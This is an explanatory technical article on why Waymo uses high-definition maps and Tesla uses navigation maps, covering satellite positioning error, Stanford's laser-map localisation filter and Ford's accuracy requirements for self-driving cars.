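# Why Waymo drives with high-definition maps and Tesla with ordinary navigation maps

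## Two kinds of map and what a car does with them

Self-driving cars use two kinds of map. A high-definition (HD) map, which a company makes in advance, records lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in three dimensions, accurate to centimetres. A standard navigation map, the kind a phone uses for directions, records the road network, road names and approximate speed limits, accurate to metres. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, equips its cars with HD maps. Tesla has used a navigation map for the route and relied on cameras and software to detect lanes, signs and signals, an approach known as map-light driving.

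Take a junction where a main road crosses a side street and only the side street has stop signs. Two cars approach on the main road at 50 km/h, one with each kind of map.

The car with the HD map already stores how many lanes the junction has, where each lane leads on the far side, how high the kerb is and where the crosswalk lies. Its map also includes the stop signs on the side street, which face away from the car. So when a van appears on the side street, the software can treat it as a vehicle that must stop, and can react early if the van is going too fast to stop. Waymo (2020) uses nearly the same example to explain what its maps are for. The sensors still have to find the van, the pedestrians and any temporary sign that a road crew put out that morning.

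The car with the navigation map has two named lines that cross, an instruction to go straight on, and a speed limit that may be wrong. It has to use its cameras to find the lanes, the kerbs and the crosswalk, and to work out whether anything controls traffic from the side street. It may see only the back of a sign, or a parked lorry may block its view. At 50 km/h, it covers the last 60 metres before the junction in a little over four seconds. People do this in unfamiliar towns all the time, and a car that can do it doesn't need a high-definition map of the town.

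Engineers use the word "prior" for the information a car's software has about a place before its sensors detect anything there. Waymo's and Tesla's cars both have priors, but they contain different amounts of information.

### What each map contains

Mercedes-Benz researchers introduced the idea of the HD map in 2010, according to *High-Definition Map Generation Technologies For Autonomous Driving* (2022), and the industry has never settled on one structure for it. Engineers at Nuro, a developer of driverless vehicles, define an HD map as one that covers everything a vehicle needs to understand and obey the traffic rules at a given place. In practice, it consists mostly of chains of short line segments for kerbs, crosswalks and lane lines, and 3D boxes for objects such as traffic signals (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales*, 2024).

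Developers store all this in layers. The layers and data sizes below come from *An Energy-Efficient High Definition Map Data Distribution Mechanism for Autonomous Driving* (2020). The contents of the lane layer are based on a product from the mapping company HERE, as described in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). The contents of the semantic layer come from *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023).

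| Layer | What it holds | Used for | Data per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectivity map | A flat picture of the road surface, made from laser measurements | Finding the car's position | More than 5 GB |
| Elevation model | Heights: kerbs, ramps, hills | Planning, sensing | 100 MB |
| Lane and road model | Each lane's direction, type, boundaries and markings | Planning, finding the car's position | 10 MB |
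| Semantic layer | Junctions, stop signs, traffic lights, parking spaces | Planning, sensing | 50 MB |

These sizes are from 2020 and describe one format, so they are only a rough guide. The surface picture takes up about 97 per cent of the data and serves only to help the car find its position. The lanes, signs and signals at our junction would take up little more space than a few photographs. Whether HD maps are too bulky or too costly therefore depends partly on which layer is meant.

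An HD map can also include information that isn't physically present for sensors to detect. Parking lots often lack stop signs where they should have them, and Waymo's maps can include "implied stops" at those places, according to Verger's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*. Waymo also maps San Francisco's marked Safety Zones. A car may not pass a bus stopped beside one at more than 10 mph unless a sign there allows otherwise.

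A navigation map contains much less than an HD map. *SATMapTR* (2025) shows in a side-by-side comparison of the same place that it gives the outline and general layout of the roads but lacks accurate road widths, lane dividers and crosswalks. In Tesla's case, Google supplies the base map, street data, satellite images, places of interest and traffic, while Tesla writes the navigation app and computes the route itself, according to *特斯拉确认正自研AI地图，将随FSD v15逐步推送* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Computing the route lets Tesla include charging stops and favor a driver's preferred roads. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, a shareholder named speed limits, parking and route choice as the worst mapping problems in its driving software, and the company's head of AI agreed that Tesla should not depend on other people's maps, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla now says it needs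 its own maps for FSD*.

Navigation maps are available in more places than HD maps. OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, covers most of the world. HD maps exist only where someone has gone to make them. Among the public collections that researchers use, one covers Boston and Singapore and another covers six American cities, according to *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's plan to enter Munich, announced in August 2026, begins with people driving its cars around the city to map it, according to Vimal (2026) in *Waymo to enter EU market with Munich robotaxi plans*.

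### Why the blue dot is not enough

Satellite positioning of the kind a phone uses isn't reliable enough for a car to find its place on an HD map and read off its surroundings.

A satellite receiver times radio signals from several satellites, converts each delay into a distance, and finds the position that best fits all the distances. Under open sky, a phone's estimate is within about 4.9 metres of its true position, according to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*. American lanes are mostly between 2.7 and 3.6 metres wide. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish three things a car may need to know: which road it is on, which lane it is in, and where it is within the lane. An error of 4.9 metres is usually small enough to identify the road but too large to be sure of the lane.

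Tall buildings make it worse in two ways, which *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Sometimes the receiver picks up echoes along with the direct signal, and they make the measured travel time too long or too short. Sometimes a building blocks the direct signal and the receiver locks on to a reflection, which travels further and so makes the satellite seem further away than it is. Receivers can use standard models to correct for errors in satellite clocks, orbits and the atmosphere, but no general model exists for echoes, because they depend on the walls around the car.

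The resulting errors can be very large. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model*, recorded satellite signals at sites in Hong Kong. On a waterfront promenade with open sky on one side, the conventional calculation had a root-mean-square error (an average that gives extra weight to large misses) of about 35 metres. Beside a high-rise, the error repeatedly jumped above 200 metres. These figures are probably near the high end of the range, because they come from a basic method with no outside corrections and include errors in height, which matter less to a car. *Robust, High-Precision GNSS Carrier-Phase Positioning with Visual-Inertial Fusion* (2023) compared a standard positioning package with its own, more elaborate method on six stretches of city driving. The average gap between the two ranged from about 4 to 38 metres,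 but the comparison had no independent ground truth, so the gap is only an estimate of the standard package's error.

Expensive satellite receivers that use correction signals can determine a position to within a few centimetres in real time. But the corrections can't help when a skyscraper blocks a satellite's signal, and tunnels have no reception at all.

### The four jobs of a map

Planning the route is the easiest job, and the navigation map is good enough for it. The car only needs to know its rough position to choose which roads to take.

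Localisation means working out the car's position and heading, together called its pose. Heading matters because a car that is wrong by one degree will be about half a metre off its intended line after 30 metres. With an HD map, the car can find its pose from the things around it. In HERE's scheme, the vehicle identifies a pole, sign or guard rail, looks up where that object stands, and works back to its own position. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) says its cars match live laser measurements against stored ones to locate themselves within 10 centimetres. A map-light car instead localises relative to the lane its cameras detect, and uses the satellite fix to tell which road it is on.

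For this job, a map doesn't need to show exactly where on Earth things are. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, says it doesn't need globally accurate maps because its localisation system uses mapped content near the vehicle. If the whole map were two metres too far north, the car's estimated position would be too, and the car would still stop at the right line.

The map can also supply a prior expectation of fixed objects, which helps most where sensors do badly, such as with a sign behind a lorry, lane lines under rain or a big, confusing interchange. It also helps against false sightings. Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps* (2021) recounts a clip, posted by a Tesla owner that year, in which the car mistook a low yellow moon for a traffic light and kept trying to slow down. A map with no traffic light at that spot would have been evidence against the sighting.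 A navigation map provides only a little of this prior information, such as a junction ahead or a likely speed limit.

Finally, a car can compare the map with the live view to check both. If the cameras find a crosswalk that the map lacks, either the detection is wrong or there has been a map change, meaning that the road no longer matches the map, and the software must decide which to trust. This is difficult because, away from construction sites, most mapped features stay put for months or years, according to Bateman and colleagues, and software that learns from a map that is nearly always right has trouble overruling it after someone rebuilds a junction.

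### Lidar, cameras and the person in the seat

Lidar is a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. A pulse that hits a kerb 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second, and an error of one billionth of a second would change the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Millions of pulses produce a cloud of 3D points. Lidar emits its own light, so it works at night, but it cannot tell a red signal from a green one.

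Cameras can, and they can read signs, but measuring distance is harder for them. Software can estimate distance by triangulating between two cameras set well apart, or by learning from huge numbers of images how size, shading and perspective relate to distance. Learned cues can mislead. Leaf Jiang, whose company sells triangulating systems, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that an adult at 50 metres and a child at 25 can look much the same. Many designs add radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and works well in rain and fog.

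A neural network finds lanes, signs and signals in the raw points and pixels from the car's sensors. It is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers tune on example scenes until its output matches the right answers. Finding these features while the car is moving is called live detection. Every self-driving car does some of it, including Waymo's.

Live detection has to be better in a driverless car than in a supervised one. In a supervised car, a person must watch the road and take over when something goes wrong, while in a driverless car nobody inside has to. Tesla sells its customers a supervised system called Full Self-Driving and also runs driverless taxis. Waymo's service is driverless. If a supervised car misses a stop sign, an attentive owner can brake, but a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct the mistake. A good record in supervised cars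 therefore doesn't directly show how well a system would perform without a driver.

### Two choices that people run together

Using lidar and using high-definition maps are separate choices, with separate reasons. People comparing Waymo and Tesla tend to combine them into "lidar and maps" and "cameras and no maps" because each company made both choices together, and because Waymo uses the same kind of sensor, lidar, to build its map and to locate the car on it. Marc Pollefeys, who has worked on camera-based driving at ETH Zurich, gave IEEE Spectrum one reason for each choice. He said that a map lets the car concentrate on whatever fails to match it, and that adding lidar and radar to cameras helps because three different sensors will very seldom make the same mistake at once. The second reason would hold just as well on an unmapped street.

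A car can have lidar or only cameras, and an HD map or only a navigation map, which makes four possible combinations. Waymo uses lidar and an HD map, along with cameras (29 on its Jaguar cars, according to Waymo). Tesla has had cameras and a navigation map. A car with only cameras could still use an HD map, whatever sensors the mapmakers used, by matching the lane lines and poles it detects to those on the map to find its position and orientation. A car with lidar but no HD map would measure each kerb precisely on arrival, but would have no record of a kerb hidden behind a parked lorry.

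Companies that use their own maps differ in how detailed they make them. Kodiak, another self-driving truck developer, uses what it calls sparse maps instead of the dense ones most of its competitors have, and considers the decision about maps one of the most important in its design. Waymo's and Tesla's approaches have also become more alike. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the HD map a "prior" and "another input" to use alongside the sensors. Tesla, after years of disparaging driving that depends on maps, said in October 2026 that it was building its own maps from what its customers' cars record.

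The two companies' choice of maps depends on how much prior information about a junction a car needs to drive through it without human supervision, and on what it costs to keep that information accurate.

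## Stanford's laser maps and ten-centimetre localisation

Researchers at Stanford University showed in two papers how a car can locate itself on an HD map far more precisely than satellite positioning allows. *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments* (Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun, 2007) describes using lasers to make a picture of the road surface in advance, then finding the car's position by matching live laser measurements to it. *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (Levinson and Thrun, 2010) describes a similar method in which the map stores both the average brightness of each patch of road and how much that brightness varied. Both papers report errors of about 10 centimetres.

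The picture shows infrared reflectivity, meaning how much of the laser's light comes back from each spot on the road. Lane paint reflects more of it than asphalt does, and tyre marks, patches and grass also reflect different amounts. Shadows don't appear in the picture.

### Lining up several drives

A person first drives the sensor car along each street, preferably several times. The car's satellite positioning is off by a different amount on each drive, so overlaying the drives without correction would show every lane line twice.

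To line up the laser scans, a program solves jointly for the car's pose at every moment of every drive. Inertial sensors and wheel counts indicate how far the car moved from one moment to the next, and satellite fixes give each pose an approximate global position. Where the car passed the same place twice, the program calculates how far one set of laser points has to move to fit over the other. It then adjusts every pose to minimise the weighted sum of squared disagreements with all these measurements. Roboticists call this GraphSLAM, where SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping.

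*Probabilistic Methods for Mapping and Localization in Arbitrary Outdoor Environments* (2008), a patent application by the three researchers behind the 2007 paper, explains how they made the calculation manageable. Satellite positioning errors change slowly, along with the atmosphere, so a thousand readings in a row can all be wrong in the same direction. The program therefore treats the error as another unknown that drifts over time. Solving for the poses and the brightness of every patch of road at once would take too long, so the program first finds the poses, using only the places the car passed more than once, and then fills in the road surface. This took a few seconds. On a four-mile loop driven twice, the program found 148 matching points and aligned the two laps without help. Typical misalignments between passes were around 5 centimetres, according to Mapping Ignorance's *One way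 Google's cars localize themselves*.

### Storing the mean and the variance

In 2007 the group deleted every laser return from above the road surface, which removed other cars, buildings and lamp posts and left a flat image with 5-centimetre pixels. In 2010 Levinson and Thrun stopped separating road returns from the rest. They divided the ground into cells of 15 by 15 centimetres and stored the average and variance of the reflectivity of all the returns in each cell. Their lidar had 64 beams, turned ten times a second and produced about a million points a second, so most cells received many returns.

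Variance lets the matching step give less weight to unreliable parts of the map. Cars that pass during mapping leave trails of odd readings, and no program can delete them all correctly, but the trails have high variance. Shiny surfaces also have high variance because they return different amounts of light at different angles. So do the edges of lane markings, because a small alignment error puts paint in a cell on one pass and asphalt on the next.

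This works only if all 64 beams give the same brightness reading for the same surface. Straight from the factory they didn't, so a cell's average would have depended on which beams hit it. Levinson and Thrun corrected this without a test target, using data from a single drive along an ordinary street. For each beam and each of its 256 possible brightness readings, they found the cells where the beam had given that reading and used the average of the other beams' readings in those cells as the corrected value.

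The finished map took up about 10 megabytes per mile. The reflectivity layer of the 2020 format described in the previous section takes up more than 5 gigabytes per mile, about 500 times as much, so the size of a localisation map depends heavily on how its makers store it.

### Searching for the offset

The Stanford car carried a combined satellite and inertial unit that gave readings 200 times a second. The unit's satellite position sometimes jumped, but its speed measurements didn't. Adding up the speeds gave a smooth track that slowly drifted from the car's true position. The software estimated only the offset between this track and the map, because the offset changed slowly and was easier to follow than the position of a moving car.

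Levinson and Thrun's later system uses a histogram filter. It lays out a grid of candidate offsets, 15 centimetres apart, within several metres of the satellite position, and calculates a probability for each. A search of three metres in every direction would have 41 by 41, or 1,681, candidates. The 2007 system used a particle filter, which follows a few hundred scattered guesses and repeatedly replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. Levinson and Thrun changed the method because a satellite fix narrows the search enough to check every candidate, which removes the risk that no guess lies near the true position.

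The filter alternates between two steps. In the motion update, it spreads each candidate's probability over its neighbours along a bell curve, because the smooth track may have drifted since the last step. This makes the estimate slightly less certain. Levinson and Thrun considered a drift of more than 45 centimetres in a tenth of a second extremely unlikely, so the filter needs to spread probability only two or three cells.

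In the measurement update, the software turns the latest laser scans into a small grid of the same form as the map, with a mean and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in each cell. It slides this live grid over the map by each candidate offset and scores the fit:

$$P(z \mid x,y,m) = \prod_{i,j} \exp\left(\frac{-\left(m_r(i-x,\,j-y) - z_r(i,j)\right)^2}{2\left(m_\sigma(i-x,\,j-y) + z_\sigma(i,j)\right)^2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

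Here $z$ is the live grid, $m$ is the map, and $(x,y)$ is the candidate offset. The terms $m_r$ and $z_r$ are the average brightness of a map cell and of the live cell lying on it, and $m_\sigma$ and $z_\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Each pair of cells contributes a factor of 1 if the two brightnesses agree, and a smaller factor the more they differ relative to their combined standard deviation. The score for the offset is the product of all these factors. (Adding the standard deviations before squaring makes the filter more tolerant than the textbook sum of variances would.)

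The exponent $\alpha$ is less than 1 and weakens the whole product. Without it, the formula would treat every cell as independent evidence, although one badly calibrated beam or one rebuilt kerb can affect many cells in the same way.

Finally, the software multiplies each candidate's score by its probability from the motion update and by a bell curve centred on the satellite position, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

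### A strip of four cells

In a simplified example, the map is a strip of four cells. The third cell contains lane paint and has a brightness of 120, and the other three are asphalt at 40. In the live scan, the paint appears in the second cell. The combined standard deviation is 20 everywhere, and there is plain asphalt beyond both ends of the strip.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
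| Map | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Live scan, no shift | 40 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Live scan, one cell to the right | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40 |

With no shift, cells 2 and 3 each disagree by 80. Each disagreement contributes 80² / (2 × 20²) = 8 to the exponent, so the score before $\alpha$ is applied is $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million. With a shift of one cell to the right, every cell agrees and the score is 1. A shift of one cell to the left, or two to the right, compares paint with asphalt in two cells and gives the same score as no shift. The car is therefore one cell, or 15 centimetres, further to the right than its track indicated.

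The satellite term hardly changes this. If the satellite error is typically a metre, moving 15 centimetres away from the fix lowers the likelihood by about 1 per cent. The exponent matters more. With an $\alpha$ of one quarter, the winning shift would be about 55 times as likely as its rivals, a more sensible level of confidence for four cells. A real scan covers a far larger patch of road, so the product can separate the candidates clearly even after the exponent weakens it.

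The car's planning software needs a single offset, and choosing the most probable one can be dangerous. If two candidates a metre apart are almost equally likely, the choice can change from one moment to the next, and the car may weave. Averaging all the candidates, weighted by probability, avoids the jumps but pulls the offset towards the middle. Levinson and Thrun compromise by raising each probability to a power greater than 1 before averaging. If one candidate has a probability of 0.6 and another, a metre away, has 0.4, the plain average lies 40 centimetres from the likelier one. Squaring the probabilities reduces that distance to 31 centimetres, and higher powers reduce it further. The car received a new offset ten times a second.

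### What the experiments measured

The 2007 car had three lasers pointing down at the road to its left, right and rear. Kerner (2015) reports in *Vehicle Localization*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, that after 20 minutes of driving on a finished map, the car's sideways error was almost always within 10 centimetres, though it sometimes reached 30 on turns. The live satellite position differed from the laser estimate by 66 centimetres on average. This difference measures the satellite error only to the extent that the laser estimate was right, but a driving test also suggested that the laser estimate was more accurate. The computer steered the car along a fixed route through the Stanford campus ten times while a person mostly worked the pedals, and all ten runs succeeded. The lane was often less than two metres wider than the car, and steering by satellite position alone failed within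 metres.

The group also tested the method with fewer sensors. With the satellite receiver off, the car could still locate itself using the lasers, wheel counts and steering angle. With the lasers alone, it tracked its position and speed reasonably well if it started from a point near its true position. Rain was a harder problem, because a wet road returns less infrared light than a dry one. The filter therefore rescaled the brightness and contrast of each scan, and of the strip of map under it, before comparing them, so a road that was darker all over could still match. In dense traffic, it ignored returns from above the road surface, so it didn't compare the cars alongside with the map.

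Position along the road was harder to determine than position across it. A solid lane line looks the same all along its length, so only stop lines, crosswalks, dashed lines and reflectors help, and these are less frequent. In their patent application, Levinson and colleagues report accuracy of 5 to 10 centimetres, compared with 50 to 100 for the best satellite systems, but note that accuracy varies more along the road.

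In the 2010 experiment, Levinson and Thrun mapped a large city block in July, then tested the map in September by driving round the block three times, for about ten minutes in dense traffic. The laser correction reduced the root-mean-square error from 66 to 9 centimetres across the road and from 87 to 12 centimetres along it. Most of the original error along the road was a constant bias of about 75 centimetres, perhaps from a wheel sensor or the satellite signal, and the filter removed it.

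The Stanford team had no independent record of the car's true position. They compared the live filter's estimates with an offline alignment of the September drive to the July map, which used more than 100 times as much data but from the same lasers. The 9-centimetre error would not include errors common to both calculations, such as those caused by a lane line that had moved between July and September.

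Levinson and Thrun also let the car steer itself. In a demonstration in Manhattan, on blocks of 11th Avenue closed to regular traffic, it kept to the centre of its lane although the street had changed considerably since it was mapped. It also completed a four-mile loop around a campus at the first attempt, in rush-hour traffic, on roads as narrow as 10 feet. The group's earlier methods had worked only on moderately wide roads in light traffic. By the time of the paper, the car had driven several hundred miles in city traffic without a localisation failure. That was impressive for 2010 but is thin evidence about rare failures. By the statistical rule of three, 300 miles without a failure is still compatible with one failure every 100 miles.

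### From Stanford to Google

Sebastian Thrun was running Google's self-driving project by October 2010, and Michael Montemerlo was on its team of roughly 15, according to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010). The project later became Waymo. Jesse Levinson wrote his Stanford thesis, *Automatic laser calibration, mapping, and localization for autonomous vehicles* (2011), under Thrun. When Google announced the project in October 2010, it mentioned detailed maps that it collected with manually driven cars, as quoted in Memex's *What Google's driving at*. Brad Templeton's website describes those maps as good enough for a car to work out its position very precisely without satellites.

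So Google's early cars had the same people and the same general idea behind them as Stanford's, but it is unknown whether they used the same algorithm. Mapping Ignorance could only infer that the 2007 method might be in Google's software, and Waymo has not published the algorithm it uses now. Waymo's 2016 description of matching live laser measurements against stored ones would fit the Stanford filter, but also many others.

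Levinson's thesis also describes a localiser that used no prerecorded laser map. Stanford's car ran it in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through a mock city, and finished the six-hour course without losing its position. But the roads there were wide enough for military vehicles. The Stanford group made laser maps to drive on narrow, busy streets.

### When the road surface changes

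The variance limits how much some changes lower the score. In the strip of four cells, a disagreement of 80 with a standard deviation of 20 divides the score by about 3,000. If traffic passed over the cell during mapping and the combined standard deviation is 80, the same disagreement divides the score by only 1.6.

If the road changes after mapping, the map and the live scans can each be very consistent and still disagree. Suppose asphalt measured close to 40 on every mapping pass, and a road crew then laid a patch that measures close to 60 on every live scan. With a combined standard deviation of 4, each cell of the patch would divide the score of the true position by about 270,000. A wrong offset that placed the patch over something of similar brightness would score higher. Levinson and Thrun therefore set a minimum for the combined standard deviation. They don't give its value, but with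 a minimum of 20, each cell would divide the score by only about 1.6, and the unchanged parts of the street could determine the result.

Neither measure helps when lane markings are repainted in a new position. The live scan in the example could also have come from a correctly tracked car on a street where a crew had painted the line one cell further left. The filter would choose the same shift with the same confidence, and it would be 15 centimetres wrong. In a city, unchanged road patches, kerbs and crosswalks would usually outweigh the line, but a motorway may have nothing else to match. Complete resurfacing causes a milder failure, because a blank surface fits every offset about equally well and the filter falls back on its inertial track and satellite positioning. Levinson and Thrun accept that severe enough changes in weather or surroundings can defeat their method.

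Later systems add a second source of information, because roadworks and weather are less likely to change both at the same time. *Robust LIDAR Localization for Autonomous Driving in Rain* (2018) combined a histogram filter on ground reflectivity with a particle filter on vertical features. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Bot Auto's self-driving trucks. Its design recognisably descends from Stanford's. One of its two maps stores the mean and variance of laser brightness in cells of 12.5 centimetres. The other divides space into cubes 80 centimetres wide and stores the average position and spread of the laser points in each, which captures the shape of the terrain, barriers and bridges. The software tries 8,000 candidate poses around the predicted one, scores each against both maps and combines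 the scores.

Cheng and colleagues found the pattern expected from the four-cell strip. Where a crew had resurfaced a highway and shifted the lane markings, matching by brightness gave a biased position, while matching by shape stayed accurate. Mowing a verge had the opposite effect, because it can lower the measured ground by as much as a metre, which disturbs matching by shape but does not change the road's brightness. They selected 23 difficult highway clips and counted a failure when the error exceeded 20 centimetres across the road, 50 centimetres along it or 0.3 degrees in heading. They compared their system with Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving packages.

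| System | What it mainly matches | Failures: new road surface (9 clips) | Failures: changed terrain (7 clips) | Failures: view blocked by trucks (7 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot Auto | Brightness and shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apollo | Brightness | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Autoware | Shape | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Bot Auto's team chose the clips and tuned all three systems, so the margin may overstate its own design's advantage. The company also remakes its maps daily where needed, and Cheng and colleagues leave out the rare cases in which brightness and shape change together.

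### Lidar localisation in 2025 and 2026

On ordinary roads, the best published errors are now well below Stanford's. On city streets, Bot Auto's root-mean-square error was about 2 centimetres across the road and 3 along it, and the largest single error was 14 centimetres. Average errors on typical highways were similar. The system uses satellite positioning only at start-up, because Cheng and colleagues found that the correction signals failed too often on long routes. It has been tested on the road for more than a million kilometres. Localisation is still weaker along the road, as the Stanford group noticed in 2006. When Cheng and colleagues switched off shape matching, the system exceeded their error limits on 4 of 15 typical highway clips, with errors along the road of up to 65 centimetres.

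A car can also localise with a much smaller map. *GroundLoc* (Steinke and Goehring, 2025) uses only lidar and stores the ground's brightness, slope and roughness in 33-centimetre cells, at about 4 megabytes per square kilometre. In an easy test, where the map came from the same drive and so nothing had changed, the average error was 0.14 metres. With maps from other drives, the error with a dense lidar was about 0.4 metres, though Steinke and Goehring suspect that inconsistent reference positions account for some of this. On a route of highways and long bridges, the same lidar without a map drifted by an average of 13 metres.

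Their seasonal test is a better guide to how maps age. Using recordings from August and January, they turned each live image to a random angle, shifted it by up to 20 metres, and counted a match as successful if the software placed the image within 2 metres and 5 degrees of its true position. The dense lidar succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with a map from the same drive and 93.1 per cent with a map from the other season. A lidar with a narrow view fell from 99.3 to 77.7 per cent. Matching is easier in a moving car because the software can start from the car's approximate position a moment earlier.

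A car that leaves the mapped area loses that advantage, because its position estimate drifts until a search near the expected position no longer finds the right place. *LP-LIL* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this case, tested on a robot in parking lots, among buildings and on city roads. Off the map, the system tracks its movement with lidar and inertial sensors. Once the surroundings begin to resemble the map again, it looks for pairs of corners with the same spacing, height difference and wall directions as pairs in the map, and accepts a match only after repeated checks agree. In six recordings the robot left the mapped area 13 times, and the system found its place again every time. On six fully mapped routes its errors were on the order of centimetres, about 40 per cent smaller than those of a method that fused the lidar and inertial measurements less directly.

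## How accurately a car must know its position

Stanford's laser maps brought a car's position error down to about 10 centimetres, compared with nearly 5 metres for a phone. Whether 10 centimetres is good enough depends on how much room a lane leaves beside the car and how often the software is allowed to be wrong. Reid, Houts and colleagues worked this out for Ford in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They concluded that the sideways error should stay below 20 centimetres on freeways and 10 centimetres on local streets 95 per cent of the time, and should almost never exceed three times those limits.

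A design's localisation pressure is how precisely and reliably the car must know its pose (its position and orientation) to drive safely. This pressure differs between a car that steers by its place on an HD map and one that steers by the lane lines its cameras see, but the geometry is the same for both.

### The room in a lane

American freeway lanes are 3.6 metres wide. Reid and colleagues considered the largest passenger vehicle that road designers plan for, which is 2.1 metres wide. In the middle of the lane, it has 75 centimetres to spare on each side. If the software's estimate of the car's sideways position is off by more than that, a wheel can be over the line while the software places the whole car inside the lane.

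Bends reduce the room, because a straight car has to fit inside a curved lane. Imagine a box around the car, long enough to cover any error in its position along the road. If the box is $L$ metres long, and the inner and outer edges of the lane have radii of $R_1$ and $R_2$ metres, Pythagoras's theorem gives the width $x$ of the widest box that fits:

$$x = \sqrt{R_2^2 - \frac{L^2}{4}} - R_1$$

The sideways error that the bend allows is half the difference between $x$ and the car's width. On freeways, Reid and colleagues accepted an error of 1.5 metres forwards or backwards, small enough for the car to find its exit ramp, which makes the box 8.8 metres long. On an interchange curve with a radius of 150 metres at the centre of the lane, $x$ is 3.54 metres and the allowed sideways error is 72 centimetres, only 3 centimetres less than on a straight lane of the same width. Local streets allow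 less error. In a right-angled turn, an error along the old road becomes an error across the new one, so Reid and colleagues set the two limits equal. On a 3-metre-wide lane with a radius of 20 metres, the bend reduces the allowed sideways error from 45 centimetres to 33.

Heading errors also reduce the car's margin within its lane. Even if the software places the car's centre correctly, a wrong heading puts the nose and tail out of place. As a rule of thumb, the margin lost is the heading error in radians times the car's length. Freeway lanes have room for an error of 1.5 degrees, which uses up 15 centimetres. Local streets are too tight for that, so Reid and colleagues allowed only half a degree there, which uses up 4 or 5 centimetres.

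| | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 3.0 m |
| Room on each side of a centred car | 0.75 m | 0.45 m |
| Left after the bend | 0.72 m | 0.33 m |
| Left after the heading error | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Error allowed 95% of the time | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |

The limits depend on the size of the car. A mid-size saloon such as the Ford Fusion, 1.85 metres wide, has limits of 72 centimetres on freeways and 44 on local streets, while a six-wheeled pickup has only 40 on freeways. Reid and colleagues left out the 2.7-metre lanes on some quiet residential streets, where their large car would have 30 centimetres to spare on each side, before allowing for bends.

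The car also needs to know its height to within about 1.3 metres, because interchanges stack roads on top of one another. It must update its position often, because a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 3.6 metres between updates if it makes ten a second. Reid and colleagues recommend 200 updates a second on freeways. Lidar and satellite receivers typically provide 10 to 20, so inertial sensors have to fill the gaps.

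### One failure in 100 million hours

The last row of the table comes from a safety target. In 2016, 1.18 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Commercial aviation was nearly a hundred times safer per mile, and Reid and colleagues aimed to match its record, which they put at two fatal crashes per 10 billion miles.

They then worked backwards from the target. About one in 172 crashes in US police records was fatal. To be more cautious, they assumed that one in 100 failures would be, so the target permits two failures in 100 million miles. They gave half of these to mechanical faults and half to the driving system. Localisation received a tenth of the driving system's share, because its errors carry over into the planning and steering software. That leaves one localisation failure in a billion miles. At 10 mph, the slowest speed they considered, this is one in 100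 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous driving.

A failure here means an error beyond the limit, such as 57 centimetres on a freeway. To work out the everyday accuracy needed to keep failures rare, Reid and colleagues assumed that errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). On such a curve, 95 per cent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, and all but one in 100 million lie within 5.73. So 95 per cent of errors must be no larger than 1.96/5.73 of the limit, or about a third. This works out to 20 centimetres on a freeway, and 10 on a local street, where the limit is 29.

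This is the weakest step, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not follow a bell curve. When a crew repaints a lane line in a new position, the laser filter described in the previous section can report a wrong position with high confidence, and its accuracy on ordinary days doesn't predict how often that will happen. The conversion also treats a rate per hour as a share of all position estimates, although a car makes 720,000 estimates an hour at the recommended update rate.

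Good systems are already accurate enough when judged by the error they stay within 95 per cent of the time. Levinson and Thrun's 2010 error of 9 centimetres across the road corresponds to about 18 centimetres at that level, which is enough for a freeway but not for a narrow street. Bot Auto's 2 centimetres corresponds to about 4, which is enough for both. Rare failures are much harder to check. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in 100 million hours would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a thousand cars running day and night. Reid and colleagues accept that test driving alone can't prove a rate that low.

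Aviation and rail require similar reliability but allow larger position errors. An aircraft that lands itself is allowed a height error of up to 5 metres, and a train's position must be accurate to within 2.5 metres to show which of two parallel tracks it is on.

### An objection to fixed limits

Kusari and Saha, in *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles*, argue that a single hard limit is too strict for real roads. Human drivers often cross a line to get round a small obstacle or a vehicle drifting towards them, and videos from Waymo and its former rival Cruise show their cars doing the same. The danger also depends on which line a car crosses, since drifting over the outer line of a motorway takes it onto the shoulder, while drifting over the inner line may cause it to hit another car.

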